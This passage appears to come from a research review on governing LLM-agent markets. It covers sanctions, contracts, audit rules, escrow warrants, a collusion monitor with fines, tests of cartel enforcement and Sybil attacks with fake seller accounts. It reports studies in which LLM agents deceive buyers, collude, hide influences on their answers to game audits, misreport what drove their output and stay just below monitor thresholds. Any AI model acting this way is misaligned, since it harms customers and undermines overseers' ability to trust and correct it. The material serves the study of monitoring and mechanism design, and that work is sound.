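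The early shortfall of about 2.6 per trader per round may have arisen because honest traders punished one another, or because the threat of anonymous punishment made traders deal less. Each unit spent on a sanction costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, so the population loses 4. Sanctions would therefore account for the whole shortfall if each trader spent about 0.65 per round, or roughly two small sanctions every three rounds. Ng and Shen give no count of sanctions, but they do report that trade volume was lowest under contracting. Traders under sanctions therefore traded more often than traders under contracts and still earned far less, which favours the first explanation.

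The complaints court's results are similarly puzzling. A victim pays a fee of 1 to file, then either wins 3, for a net gain of 2, or is fined 2, for a net loss of 3. Filing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 60%, and a genuine victim should nearly always win because the adjudicator checks each complaint against a public ledger of trades. The penalty also looks large enough to deter cheating. If cheating on a one-unit swap gains about 1 and a conviction costs 5, convicting one defector in five would make cheating unprofitable. Yet Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged traders from filing, and that the court rarely prosecuted anyone. Again, a court that was rarely used should not have reduced traders' earnings by 30% from the baseline.

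Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. But the regulator in their governance condition also punishes, with fines of 2, then 4, then 6 and finally a three-round suspension, and traders in that condition did at least as well as in the baseline. Unlike the court and the sanctions, the regulator acts without any victim having to pay. The results fit the narrower conclusion that enforcement should not depend on volunteers, but they come from single runs, so this hypothesis still needs testing.

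### Contracts in the marketplace and in simpler games

Contracting reduced the number of trades from 12,563 in the baseline to 2,717. Mediation, the only other lever for which Ng and Shen give a total, had 8,330. Traders drafted 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, traders breached 708, or 21%. Ng and Shen attribute the drop in trades to the slow process of proposing, reviewing and signing contracts, agents' reluctance to risk a penalty, and the loss of trust after each breach. They add that an honest trader gains nothing from a clause that binds it to do what it would have done anyway.

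A trader who fails to deliver one unit saves about 1 point and pays 6, so even a selfish agent loses by breaching a contract for fewer than six units. Presumably the breaches came from trolls, whose scripts don't account for penalties, or from traders who had promised more than they could deliver. A heavier penalty would have done little to deter either group. If trolls committed all 708 breaches, compensation alone brought each honest trader about 236 points, a fifth of its total. That would help explain why earnings under contracting were only 7% below the baseline even though there were 78% fewer trades.

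An earlier comparison, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had ranked contracts first. It had six language models play four simple games in which everyone ends up worse off if each player makes the move that is individually best. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism added, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. A contract in these games is a payment between players that depends on their moves, such as a reward for cooperating. The players vote on one proposal at the start, so they don't have to negotiate terms for each trade.

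The starting point probably matters more than the difference in procedure. Tewolde and colleagues began with one-off games in which nearly everyone cheated, which left a lever a great deal of room to improve the outcome. When they let the same players meet repeatedly and remember past moves, the score rose to 0.59 without any contract. Every condition in Ng and Shen's marketplace, including the baseline, had repeated meetings and records of past conduct. A contract adds much less to a market where traders have lasting partners and reason to keep them.

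### Which reports are worth auditing

The marketplace ledger recorded every defection, so an auditor had nothing to uncover. Audits are useful when cheating stays hidden until someone investigates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out mathematically which agents to audit.

In their model, a platform pays each agent according to what the agent reports about itself, such as the grade of its goods. The platform announces in advance how likely it is to audit each possible report. An audit always exposes a lie. An agent that falsely reports grade k therefore expects

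pay(k) − p(k) × F(k)

where p(k) is the audit probability for that report and F(k) the penalty. An honest agent keeps its pay whether or not the platform audits it. Each agent picks whatever earns it most. Where several outcomes are possible, Das, Yu and Zhang assume the one that is worst for the platform, so their guarantees do not depend on the agents' goodwill.

The smallest example has two grades. Half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. The platform audits claims to the higher grade with probability p, and an agent caught making a false claim pays a penalty of 4. A low-grade agent expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from honesty, so it lies when p is below 1/4 and tells the truth when p is above it. The platform's payoff per agent jumps at that point from 0.25 to nearly 1.88. Auditing more than this only adds costs, because every agent is already honest. The platform should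 never audit claims to the lower grade, since no agent gains by claiming less than it deserves.

With more grades, the audit rate has to rise with the payment. Suppose three grades pay 1, 2 and 3, with penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If the platform audits only claims to the top grade, liars will move to the middle one. To keep everyone honest, it must hold the expected value of every false claim just below 1, which is what the lowest-grade agents earn honestly. That requires auditing slightly more than 29% of middle claims and 44% of top claims.

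As in Becker's formula, larger penalties can make up for fewer audits. In the two-grade example, doubling the penalty to 8 halves the break-even audit rate to 1/8 without changing how the agents behave. Das and colleagues prove that in their model raising penalties never lowers the platform's best achievable payoff or the best achievable total welfare. Their proof assumes that audits never err, and they leave noisy audits to future work. Suppose one audit in twenty wrongly penalized an honest agent. Halving the audits and doubling the penalty would leave the average loss to honest agents unchanged, but half as many would be penalized, and each would lose 8 over a claim worth 2.

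A platform also needs more audit capacity than it expects to use. With 1,000 agents in the two-grade example, honest reporting leads to 500 claims to the higher grade and about 125 audits. If all 1,000 agents claimed the higher grade, the platform would need 250 audits to keep checking a quarter of those claims. If it can't do that many, mass lying can persist, because each liar's chance of being caught falls as more agents lie.

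If nearly all agents deserve the top grade, paying the few who falsely claim it can cost less than auditing everyone to find them, so preventing all lying isn't always worthwhile. The best policy also depends on whose benefit counts. In simulations by Das and colleagues, the policy that was best for the platform involved more auditing and allowed less lying than the policy that was best for total welfare. An overpayment is a loss to the platform, but in total welfare it cancels out against the liar's gain.

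### Audits that reward concealment

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* describes a setting where giving the boldest claims the most scrutiny backfires. A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier tests a rating by altering the corresponding part of the input a few times and counting how often the answer changes. The verifier lacks the resources to test every part, so it concentrates on those the model rated as important. The model loses points for any gap between its rating and the test result.

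Honest ratings lose points too, because the test is noisy. Suppose that altering one factor changes the answer 80% of the time. With three trials, the measured rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a truthful rating of 0.8 never matches it exactly. The expected loss from an audit is

(rating − true influence)² + true influence × (1 − true influence) / number of trials

For the truthful rating this comes to 0.16 / 3, or about 0.053. A rating of 0 would lose 0.693 if the verifier tested it, but a verifier that allocates audits in proportion to the ratings never tests a factor rated 0. With two such factors and one audit, a model that rates both truthfully has an expected loss of 0.053, while a model that conceals both by rating them 0 loses nothing.

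The remedy is to set aside a fixed share of the audits and spread it evenly, whatever the model reports. If this floor is 10%, each concealed factor in the example has a 5% chance of an audit. Concealing both then carries an expected loss of 2 × 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.069, compared with 0.053 for honesty. The total number of audits stays the same. The floor needed depends on the noise. If each factor changed the answer only half the time, the break-even floor would be 25% by the same calculation.

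The experimenters tested this on 4,000 sets of measured influences, using a simulated reporter that always maximised its score. The reporter concealed 36.9% of factors under proportional audits and none when the audit probability was fixed. With a 10% floor, it reported about 98% of factors truthfully. In another test, the experimenters gave the reporter a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checked. It then exaggerated instead of concealing, overstating 63% of the factors.

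This result is compatible with the advice from Das and colleagues. In their model, a high claim earns more money and audits don't penalize honest agents, so liars exaggerate. In the explanation game, a high rating earns nothing and leads to a test that deducts points even when the rating is true, so liars understate. Both results suggest auditing the reports that a liar would want to make. If a marketplace inspected only the sellers who declared defects, sellers would soon stop declaring them.

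Five Qwen and DeepSeek models from 2026 then played the same game. As the first section described, they chose the more profitable report when they saw its payoff and did much worse when they had only the audit rule. The wording of the two conditions explains part of this gap. When the payoffs were visible, the experimenters told the models to pick the option with the highest reward, which mainly tests whether a model can find the largest number in a list. The task was harder with only the audit rule, although the experimenters gave a strong hint by telling the models that proportional auditing practically never checked factors rated 0.

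Experience partly made up for the missing payoffs. When the models played repeated rounds and saw their running score, they concealed more under proportional audits than under fixed ones. In a longer game of 20 rounds, the two strongest models showed this difference early and maintained it.

Some false reports had nothing to do with incentives. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about a woman and a man interviewing for an engineering job and chose which of them was good at maths. It rated the candidates' identities as having no influence on its answer, but the answer changed when the experimenters altered those identities. The model may have been unable to identify what drove its answer. An audit that does not depend on the rating can still catch such an error, but a penalty cannot deter a mistake that the agent is unaware of making.

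### Letting buyers do the auditing

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method of governance that leaves the checking to buyers. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, another model from 2024. A high-quality product costs the seller 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying. An honest sale earns the seller 4 on a high-quality product or 1 on a low-quality one, while selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns 6 and leaves the buyer 4 worse off.

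In one version of the market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a warrant by placing 8 in escrow. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1, and the seller forfeited the escrow if the claim was false. A false claim under warrant earned 6 − 8p, where p is the chance of a challenge, so cheating was no longer worthwhile once p exceeded 1/4.

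Over five runs of each version, deceptive sales averaged 45.8 (13% of all sales) with ratings alone and 14.0 (3%) with warrants. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' gains nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485.

The sellers seem to have changed their conduct without being punished. With warrants, the average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales at a profit of 4 each, 83 honest low-quality sales at 1 each and 14 deceptive sales at 6 each. The profits total 1,625.4, exactly the figure that Lei, Nguyen and colleagues report. Each successful challenge would have lowered that total by 8, so no seller forfeited escrow unless the profit figures leave forfeitures out. The buyers' gains also match a market with no challenges.

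However, a purely calculating seller would not have been deterred, because warrants were optional. Buyers had more money than they could spend on the available goods, and every listed product sold, with or without a warrant. A secould therefore have cheated without a warrant and earned 6 at no risk. For the same reason, no seller lost a sale because of ratings, so a calculating seller in the ratings-only market would have cheated every time. The actual sellers there cheated in 13% of sales, so incentives alone do not explain either result.

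Lei and colleagues gave sellers in the warrant market instructions that described the rule and included a worked example of the loss from a challenged false claim. The sellers may have responded to the threat of this loss, or the instructions' emphasis on truth and warrants may have made honesty seem expected. Running the market with the same text but an escrow of zero would help to separate these explanations.

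Other runs suggest that wording matters a great deal. In a separate set of ratings-only runs that included interviews with sellers about cheating, sellers listed an average of 131.6 deceptive products. When the researchers instead opened the ratings-only market with a message about rising fees, a price war or a debt crisis, deceptive sales fell to between 7 and 10. Those differences are larger than the effect of the warrants. After the price-war message, warrants made almost no difference, with 8.0 deceptive sales against 9.8. Lei and colleagues attribute this to squeezed profit margins, but the platform set all prices and the message did not change them, so the sellers were reacting to what they were told about margins.

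### When an audit changes conduct

An audit can deter an agent only if the agent has information about it before acting, which SWARM's scripts never had. An LLM agent can get that information from its instructions, its observations of the market or its memory of past rounds. An operator who adds audits to a platform without telling the agents should expect no change in behavior until some agents have been fined, and no change even then if the agents keep no memory between sessions.

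Agents also have to understand the rule, and the models in the explanation game often did not. Similarly, Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts did not help GPT-4o and a small Qwen model cooperate, even in a game where cooperating was already in each player's interest. An operator can make the rule easier to understand by announcing the expected loss as a number, as Lei and colleagues did in part. It can publish the overall audit rate and the penalty but keep secret which reports it will audit next, so that the audits stay hard to game.

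Finally, a penalty deters an agent only if it works against the agent's goal. The traders in both marketplaces had instructions to maximise a score, and a fine reduced that score. An agent told to do damage, or to finish a task whatever the consequences, has no such reason to hold back. Ng and Shen's trolls defected regardless of the loss to themselves, and the most-punished agent in *Guardrails Between Agents* kept offending. To stop such agents, an operator needs preventive measures, such as a mediator that completes both sides of a trade or a rule that lets others cut them off.

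Operators rarely know which kind of agent they have, but an experimenter can find out in a simulation by keeping the wording of the rule fixed and changing only the size of the penalty, from well below the break-even point to well above it. If cheating drops as the penalty passes that point, the agents are weighing the threat. If cheating stays the same at every penalty size, a bigger fine will not help, because the agents have missed or misunderstood the rule, do not care, or are responding to its wording.

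## Monitoring and fines against collusion in a two-firm market

When two firms collude, both gain, and the customers who lose may never notice, whereas a cheated trader knows it and can complain. A measure against collusion therefore needs a monitor that can infer it from market data. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, combined it with fines and tested it on pairs of LLM agents that decide how much to produce. A small example of how firms compete on quantity makes their results easier to judge.

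### One product, two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first one earns

(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10) × q₁ = (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

For any given q₂, firm 1's profit is largest when q₁ = (90 − q₂) / 2. If both firms follow that rule, each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × 30 = 900. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing its own output alone. Economists treat it as the competitive outcome for a market with two firms, although with many firms the price would fall further, towards the cost of 10 per unit.

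The firms would earn more by colluding to make only 45 units in total, or 22.5 each. The price would then be 55, and each firm would earn 45 on each of its 22.5 units, or 1,012.5 per round. That is 112.5 more than under competition, and customers would pay 15 more for every unit.

Each firm is tempted to break this deal. If one keeps to 22.5 units, the other's most profitable output is 33.75. The price drops to 43.75, and the cheat earns 1,139.06, a one-round gain of 126.56, while its partner's profit falls to 759.38. But if the partner then returns to making 30 units permanently, the cheat loses 112.5 in every later round, so two rounds of retaliation cancel the gain. The deal can hold without a contract or even messages between the firms if each expects the other to retaliate and values the next round's profit at 53% or more of this round's.

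### Dividing two products between two firms

Firms that sell several products can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took their simulated market from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024). That paper, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that agents running on older OpenAI models quickly divided two products between them when each firm could make a different one more cheaply.

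The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. One firm makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, the other has the opposite costs, and neither can make more than 100 units a round. In the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, both prices are 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could then cheat by making 20 units of its rival's product and earn another 200 that round.

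### A written ban and a rulebook with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents saw up to 30 past rounds of outputs, prices, profits and market shares, and kept notes between rounds, but could not message each other. They ran on three inexpensive models from 2025: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six configurations paired a model with itself, and the other three covered each pairing of different models. Each configuration had 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

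The first condition had no governance. In the second, each agent's prompt contained a ban on coordinating output, on specialising in some products while leaving others to the competitor, and on holding back output to raise prices. The prompt also included a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nobody enforced the ban.

The third condition added a public rulebook, a machine-readable file that lists the statuses a firm can have, the permitted moves between them and the penalties. A monitor, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, examines the market data for four patterns:

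- the firms change their output in the same direction at the same time
- the firms' outputs stay unusually close to each other for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

When a pattern crosses its threshold, the monitor opens a case with the evidence attached. A controller then checks that the rulebook allows the proposed change of status, applies it and records it in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

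A firm first gets a warning with no fine. It then faces fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort a suspension of several rounds. Two clean rounds earn a firm a credit that lowers its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire. Every round, both firms read a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the fines to meet Becker's condition, so the expected fine has to outweigh the extra profit from collusion. Full market division earns a firm 356 more per round than competition does. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the controller would have to impose it in at least 57% of rounds. At the 100% rate, 20% of rounds would be enough.

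### The collusion tier

The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, which combines two measures of market structure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, measures how far one firm dominates a product. With two firms, it runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. It runs from 0 to 1.

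Even competing firms specialise somewhat here, because their costs differ. The Nash equilibrium has an HHI of 0.54 and a CV of 0.27. The tier therefore depends on the percentages by which the HHI and the more specialised firm's CV exceed these values.

| Tier | Label | Excess over the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence | None on either measure |
| 1 | Mild | Some, but below the limits for tier 2 |
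| 2 | Moderate | CV above 0.25 or HHI above 0.15 |
| 3 | Strong | CV above 0.75, or HHI above 0.50, or CV above 0.50 with HHI above 0.30 |
| 4 | Severe | CV above 1.50, or HHI above 0.80, or CV above 1.0 with HHI above 0.50 |

The rulebook made a large difference on this scale, and the written ban made almost none.

| Average over 90 runs | No governance | Written ban | Rulebook with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
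| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| CV excess, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit of both firms per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The mean tier fell in all six configurations, to between 1.53 and 2.07. All six would change in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, which is the strongest result this kind of test can give with six configurations. GPT-5 Mini playing against itself did worse under the written ban (3.60) than with no governance (2.93).

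Over the 90 runs, the controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines (nearly five per run) and 12 suspensions. Only nine runs had no sanctions. The rulebook worked mostly by correcting firms after they had started to specialise, and much less by deterring them from starting.

### Whether lower tiers meant less collusion

Two of the monitor's four patterns, domination of a product and specialisation, are also the measures that make up the tier. The notices told firms to "diversify across commodities", and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had chosen the fine schedule in pilot runs by how well it reduced severe tiers. The experiment therefore shows that agents will change a quantity when a regulator measures it, fines them for it and tells them which way to move it. A plain ban did not produce this change. Customers benefit from it only if the tier tracks the harm to them.

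In this market it can fail to do so in both directions. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The table applies the price and profit formulas and the tier definition to that pattern and three others.

| Each firm's output (cheaper product / other product) | Price of both products | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
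| 60 / 0 (full division) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5 (Lin and colleagues' agents) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 35 / 20 (both firms cut all output by a quarter) | 72.5 | 1,588 | 0 |

The 80/5 pattern counts as severe collusion, although customers pay less than under competition and the firms earn slightly less. Either firm could have raised its profit to about 1,703 by making 57.5 units of its main product and 10 of the other. Firms that lose profit by overproducing have misjudged the market, and it is hard to call them a cartel. In the last row, both firms hold back output as in the one-product example, and customers pay the highest price in the table. The tier is 0 because cutting all output by the same proportion leaves market shares and specialisation unchanged. The monitor might catch the cut itself, when both outputs fall together, but the tier would not reflect any harm.

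The profit figures do not show which pattern the agents followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.63 with no governance. This matches the profit of a whole run divided by the Nash profit of a single round (2,889 for both firms), minus one, so it mostly reflects the number of rounds rather than a gain from collusion. One of the notices they reproduce dates from round 25, so runs lasted at least that long. If they lasted exactly 25 rounds, ungoverned firms earned 11% more than in the Nash equilibrium. If they lasted 28 or more, the firms earned less than in that equilibrium, and at the 50 rounds that Lin and colleagues used, the shortfall would be 45%.

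The rulebook lowered total profit by 13,014 per run, or 16%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the drop to both weaker collusion and the fines. If each fine took one round's Nash profit from a firm, fines would explain about half of the drop. The results do not include average prices, which would show directly whether customers gained.

### Which part of the rulebook did the work

The rulebook condition introduced the monitor, the fines, the notices and the path back to good standing together. As with the warrants in TruthMarketTwin, the agents may have responded to the penalty or to the wording, which in this case advised them to diversify. A run with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects. An experiment in a simulated town, described later, separates recording from enforcement in a similar way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied some settings one at a time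 during development, including how prominent the fines were, but they do not report the results.

The written ban is a poor substitute for that comparison, because its failure is weak evidence of how a better prompt would do. The text was the same every round and gave each firm no information about its own conduct. After forbidding market division, it also instructed each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its profit.

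The size of the fines probably matters. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar test in which firms set prices and an LLM acting as a "Warden" imposed fines. With two or three firms, the Warden generally had little effect, and under some instructions to the firms it had no benefit. Its fines were a few percent of overall profit, far below the 35% at which fines start in *Institutional AI*. The game and the detector also differed, so fine size is only the most obvious explanation for the weak effect.

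A fine's effect on prices also depends on how it is calculated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. In the one-product example, an expected fine of 25 reduces the firms' profit by 25 whatever they charge, so if they collude at all, 55 is still the best price. A fine of 35% of profit also leaves the best price unchanged, because the price that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the remaining 65%.

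Now suppose a court may order the firms to repay everything they charged above the competitive price of 40. If it does so a quarter of the time, the cartel's best price falls to 50. If it does so half the time, the best price is 40 and the firms gain nothing by colluding.

Like SWARM's circuit breaker, the fines in *Institutional AI* depend on a threshold that firms can stay just inside. The rulebook's recovery limit for a product's HHI is 0.65, which a market can meet with one firm making 77% of the sales. A market at that limit is already in tier 2. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk that firms will stay just inside the threshold. They list markets with three or more firms, and markets where firms can communicate, as further tests. Having only two firms also makes monitoring easier, since there is no need to identify which members of a larger group are coordinating.

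### Testing whether anyone punishes a cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) raise a more basic objection to scores like the tier. A cartel holds together because members expect punishment if they cheat, so high prices or divided markets are evidence of collusion only if a rival would retaliate. The same prices can come from agents that misread their market or follow a fixed rule of thumb. As long as nobody cheats, an observer cannot distinguish these cases from the record of past play.

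To solve this, the researchers pause a simulated market and copy it, including each agent's history, notes and upcoming random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for a single round, for instance by cutting its price by 10%. They then let both versions continue and compare the other agent's behaviour. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. If the rival also goes to 1.63 in the next round of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, so its response is 1 per unit of the cut.

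Even without a cartel, a firm that cares only about this round's profit will partly match a rival's price cut. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit the rival cuts. They call the response enforcement if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it.

The comparison depends on the two copies being identical until the forced cut. Tran and Yu checked this by running pairs with no cut. With models they ran on their own servers, the copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. With OpenAI's models, which they could reach only over the internet, the copies agreed in 23% to 45% of calls. This makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them.

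To check that the test could detect punishment, the researchers also ran it on agents known to punish. When a rival cheated by cutting its price, simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the cheat lost money. A small language model instructed to punish responded by 1.72 per unit of deviation. The test failed in one of these checks, a trading market where agents told to punish could see only the total of all orders. Random orders from other traders kept triggering their punishments, so they reacted hardly any more to a real deviation than to noise.

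The clearest result comes from two sets of small models that Tran and Yu trained by rewarding profit. One set trained against a rival that always copied the model's last price, the other against a rival that often undercut it. When a trained model then played against a copy of itself, pairs of both kinds could charge about twice their cost and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first set, neither firm responded when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut raised the profit of the firm that made it. These models had learned to avoid cuts that a rival would punish, but had not learned to punish cuts themselves. In the second set, the rival matched the cut in full and the firm that made it lost profit, although this held in only four of nine training runs. Scores based on prices or profits could not distinguish the two kinds of pair.

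GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, was the only one of nine language models given just a prompt that punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, lowering its price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. When Tran and Yu rebuilt one of those sessions and told the agents that only the current period counted, the response fell to 0.40 per unit, about what a firm with no interest in the future would do. The agents' notes were a poor guide to whether they would punish, since other models also wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never started one.

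For most of the other models, high prices seemed to come from the numbers in the prompt. Multiplying every cost and price by ten should not change how profitable a strategy is, yet it moved six of seven models to a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices. Tran and Yu tested mainly small open models, and a one-round test would not detect a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating, so stronger agents may well punish more often.

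Nobody has reported testing whether retaliation sustains the division of products between firms in the *Institutional AI* market. An experimenter could copy an ungoverned run in which the firms have divided the products, force one firm to make 20 units of its rival's product and see whether the rival retaliates. If retaliation sustains the division, a regulator can weaken the trust between the firms, for example by hiding each firm's output from the other or by offering leniency to the first firm that reports the deal. Idowu and colleagues include leniency among the human mechanisms that could carry over to AI. If the agents have merely misread the market, there is no deal to report, and better information about demand might do more than a fine.

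### Measuring the harm directly

Customers are worse off at a price of 70 whether or not anyone enforces it, so *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by the harm it does to others. Its agents are members of a team rather than competitors, and they should work towards one goal, such as sharing out software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. The simulation can calculate the best possible result, and therefore how far the team falls short of it.

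Each agent's regret is how much more it could have earned with a different action while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. It is positive when the suspected colluders, on average, came closer than the outsiders to the most they could have earned. Separately, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

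The two measures often disagree. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a team a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had no private channel. Across 19 models, the rating of the messages rose by 0.51 points on average, a clear effect. The advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. They call plans without matching actions "collusion on paper". They also state that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, but the evidence from actions is that 11 of the 19 models had an advantage above zero, about what chance would produce.

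Another test of monitoring used pairs of agents instructed to favour each other. A second language model read their private channel and posted any coalition plans on the team's public board. The coalition's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 matched pairs of runs. This is cleaner evidence for monitoring than the tier results, because the monitor read messages while the outcome was measured from actions, and because nobody was fined. The size of the reduction is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.1.

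Applying this approach to a market requires a different benchmark, since competing firms have no shared goal. The natural choice is the price customers would pay under competition. By that benchmark, the equal cut in output would count as harmful, but the 80/5 pattern would not. The monitor is harder to transfer because it depends on colluders putting their plans into messages, and the firms in *Institutional AI* could not send messages.

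## Identity checks against sellers with many accounts

The fines in *Institutional AI* always went to the right firm because the market had only two firms, and neither could leave and return under another name. On an open platform, a banned seller may need only a few seconds to open another account. Sybil attacks exploit this by using many accounts, and they can defeat ratings, audits and bans at once.

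### How one seller fakes a reputation

Suppose a platform shows every seller's average rating out of 100, and buyers avoid sellers below 90. A dishonest seller has four genuine ratings that average 70. It opens eight buyer accounts, and each one buys something from it. The money only moves between the seller's own accounts, so the purchases cost it only transaction fees. Each buyer account then leaves a rating of 100, which lifts the average to (4 × 70 + 8 × 100) / 12 = 90.

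When real buyers arrive, the seller delivers bad goods and its rating starts to fall. It can slow the fall with more fake ratings. Once the platform bans the account, or its rating is too low to recover, the seller switches to a second account whose reputation it has built in the same way.

An audit can still expose the bad sales, but a fine can take only what the account holds, and a seller with spare accounts can keep each one nearly empty. Penalties that grow with each offence are even less effective against such a seller. The regulator in Ng and Shen's marketplace warned an offender before fining it, so a trader that changed its name after every warning would never have been fined. If a platform limits spending per account, each extra account also raises the total the seller can spend.

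Distrusting new accounts is also only a partial solution, because honest newcomers who start with a bad score struggle to make their first sale. But if newcomers start with a good score, a banned seller can get one by opening a new account.

### The Lemon Market

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated this attack in the Lemon Market, a used-car market named after the economists' term for a bad used car. All the traders are LLM agents, with twelve sellers and twelve buyers trading for 50 rounds. Cars come in four grades, from poor to mint. A poor car is worth $5,000 to the buyer, while a mint car is worth up to $50,000 and is priced between $42,500 and $50,000.

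In each round a buyer sees up to five random listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's score, and may bid on one or pass. The buyer learns the true quality only after paying, and can then vote the seller up or down. The seller's score is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes.

One deceptive agent controls 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the twelve seller accounts. It uses all of them to sell poor cars as better ones, and writes in a different style for each so that the listings do not look related. A new account starts with a score of 0.8. When an account's score drops below 0.3, the agent abandons it and opens another. If the starting score counts as eight upvotes and two downvotes, the drop takes six to eight downvotes.

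Karten and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds, once with scores visible to buyers and once with scores hidden. They describe results from the markets with visible scores, so those results do not show how much the scores helped. The sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on that model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. When there were three false sellers, they received less than 5% of revenue with every buyer model. When there were nine, they received between 10% and 17%, and Gemini buyers were fooled least often.

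Buyers could lose heavily even at these shares, which look low for accounts that made up three quarters of the sellers. Suppose every car is advertised as mint and sells for $46,250, the middle of the price range. An honest purchase leaves the buyer $3,750 better off and a false one leaves it $41,250 worse off, so buyers as a group lose money once more than one purchase in twelve is false. With six false sellers, the Gemini buyers' consumer surplus (the value of what they bought minus what they paid) was deeply negative.

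Trade also shrank, from about ten bids per round with three false sellers to six with nine. Some of this was unavoidable because there were fewer cars from honest sellers. But if each seller lists one car, a buyer who sees five of the twelve will find at least one from an honest seller 84% of the time, even with nine false sellers. The shortage of these cars therefore explains less than half of the drop. The rest is trade that honest sellers lost because buyers could not tell them from the false ones.

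The experimenters then instructed the Gemini buyers to be more suspicious, comparing each price with the claimed quality and checking the seller's score. In the market with six false sellers, this cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers close to breaking even, while the amount of trade stayed about the same.

None of these conditions includes an identity check, so they show how well buyers protect themselves without one. To measure what a check would add, the experimenters could stop the deceiver from opening replacement accounts and leave everything else the same.

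### A trained buyer that rarely buys

Karten and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, as a buyer in this market. They rewarded it for detecting false sellers (40% of the reward), for its own surplus (30%) and for the health of the market (30%). As the buyer improved, the number of false accounts it faced rose from three of the twelve to about seven. It detected 87% to 95% of false sellers throughout and finished at 92%. Its rate of buying from false sellers stayed below 13% and ended at 11%.

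The untrained model already detected 88%, so most of this ability predates training. The detection rate is also hard to interpret. A buyer can only bid or pass, not report a seller, so detection presumably means declining to buy, and a buyer that never bought anything would count as detecting every false seller.

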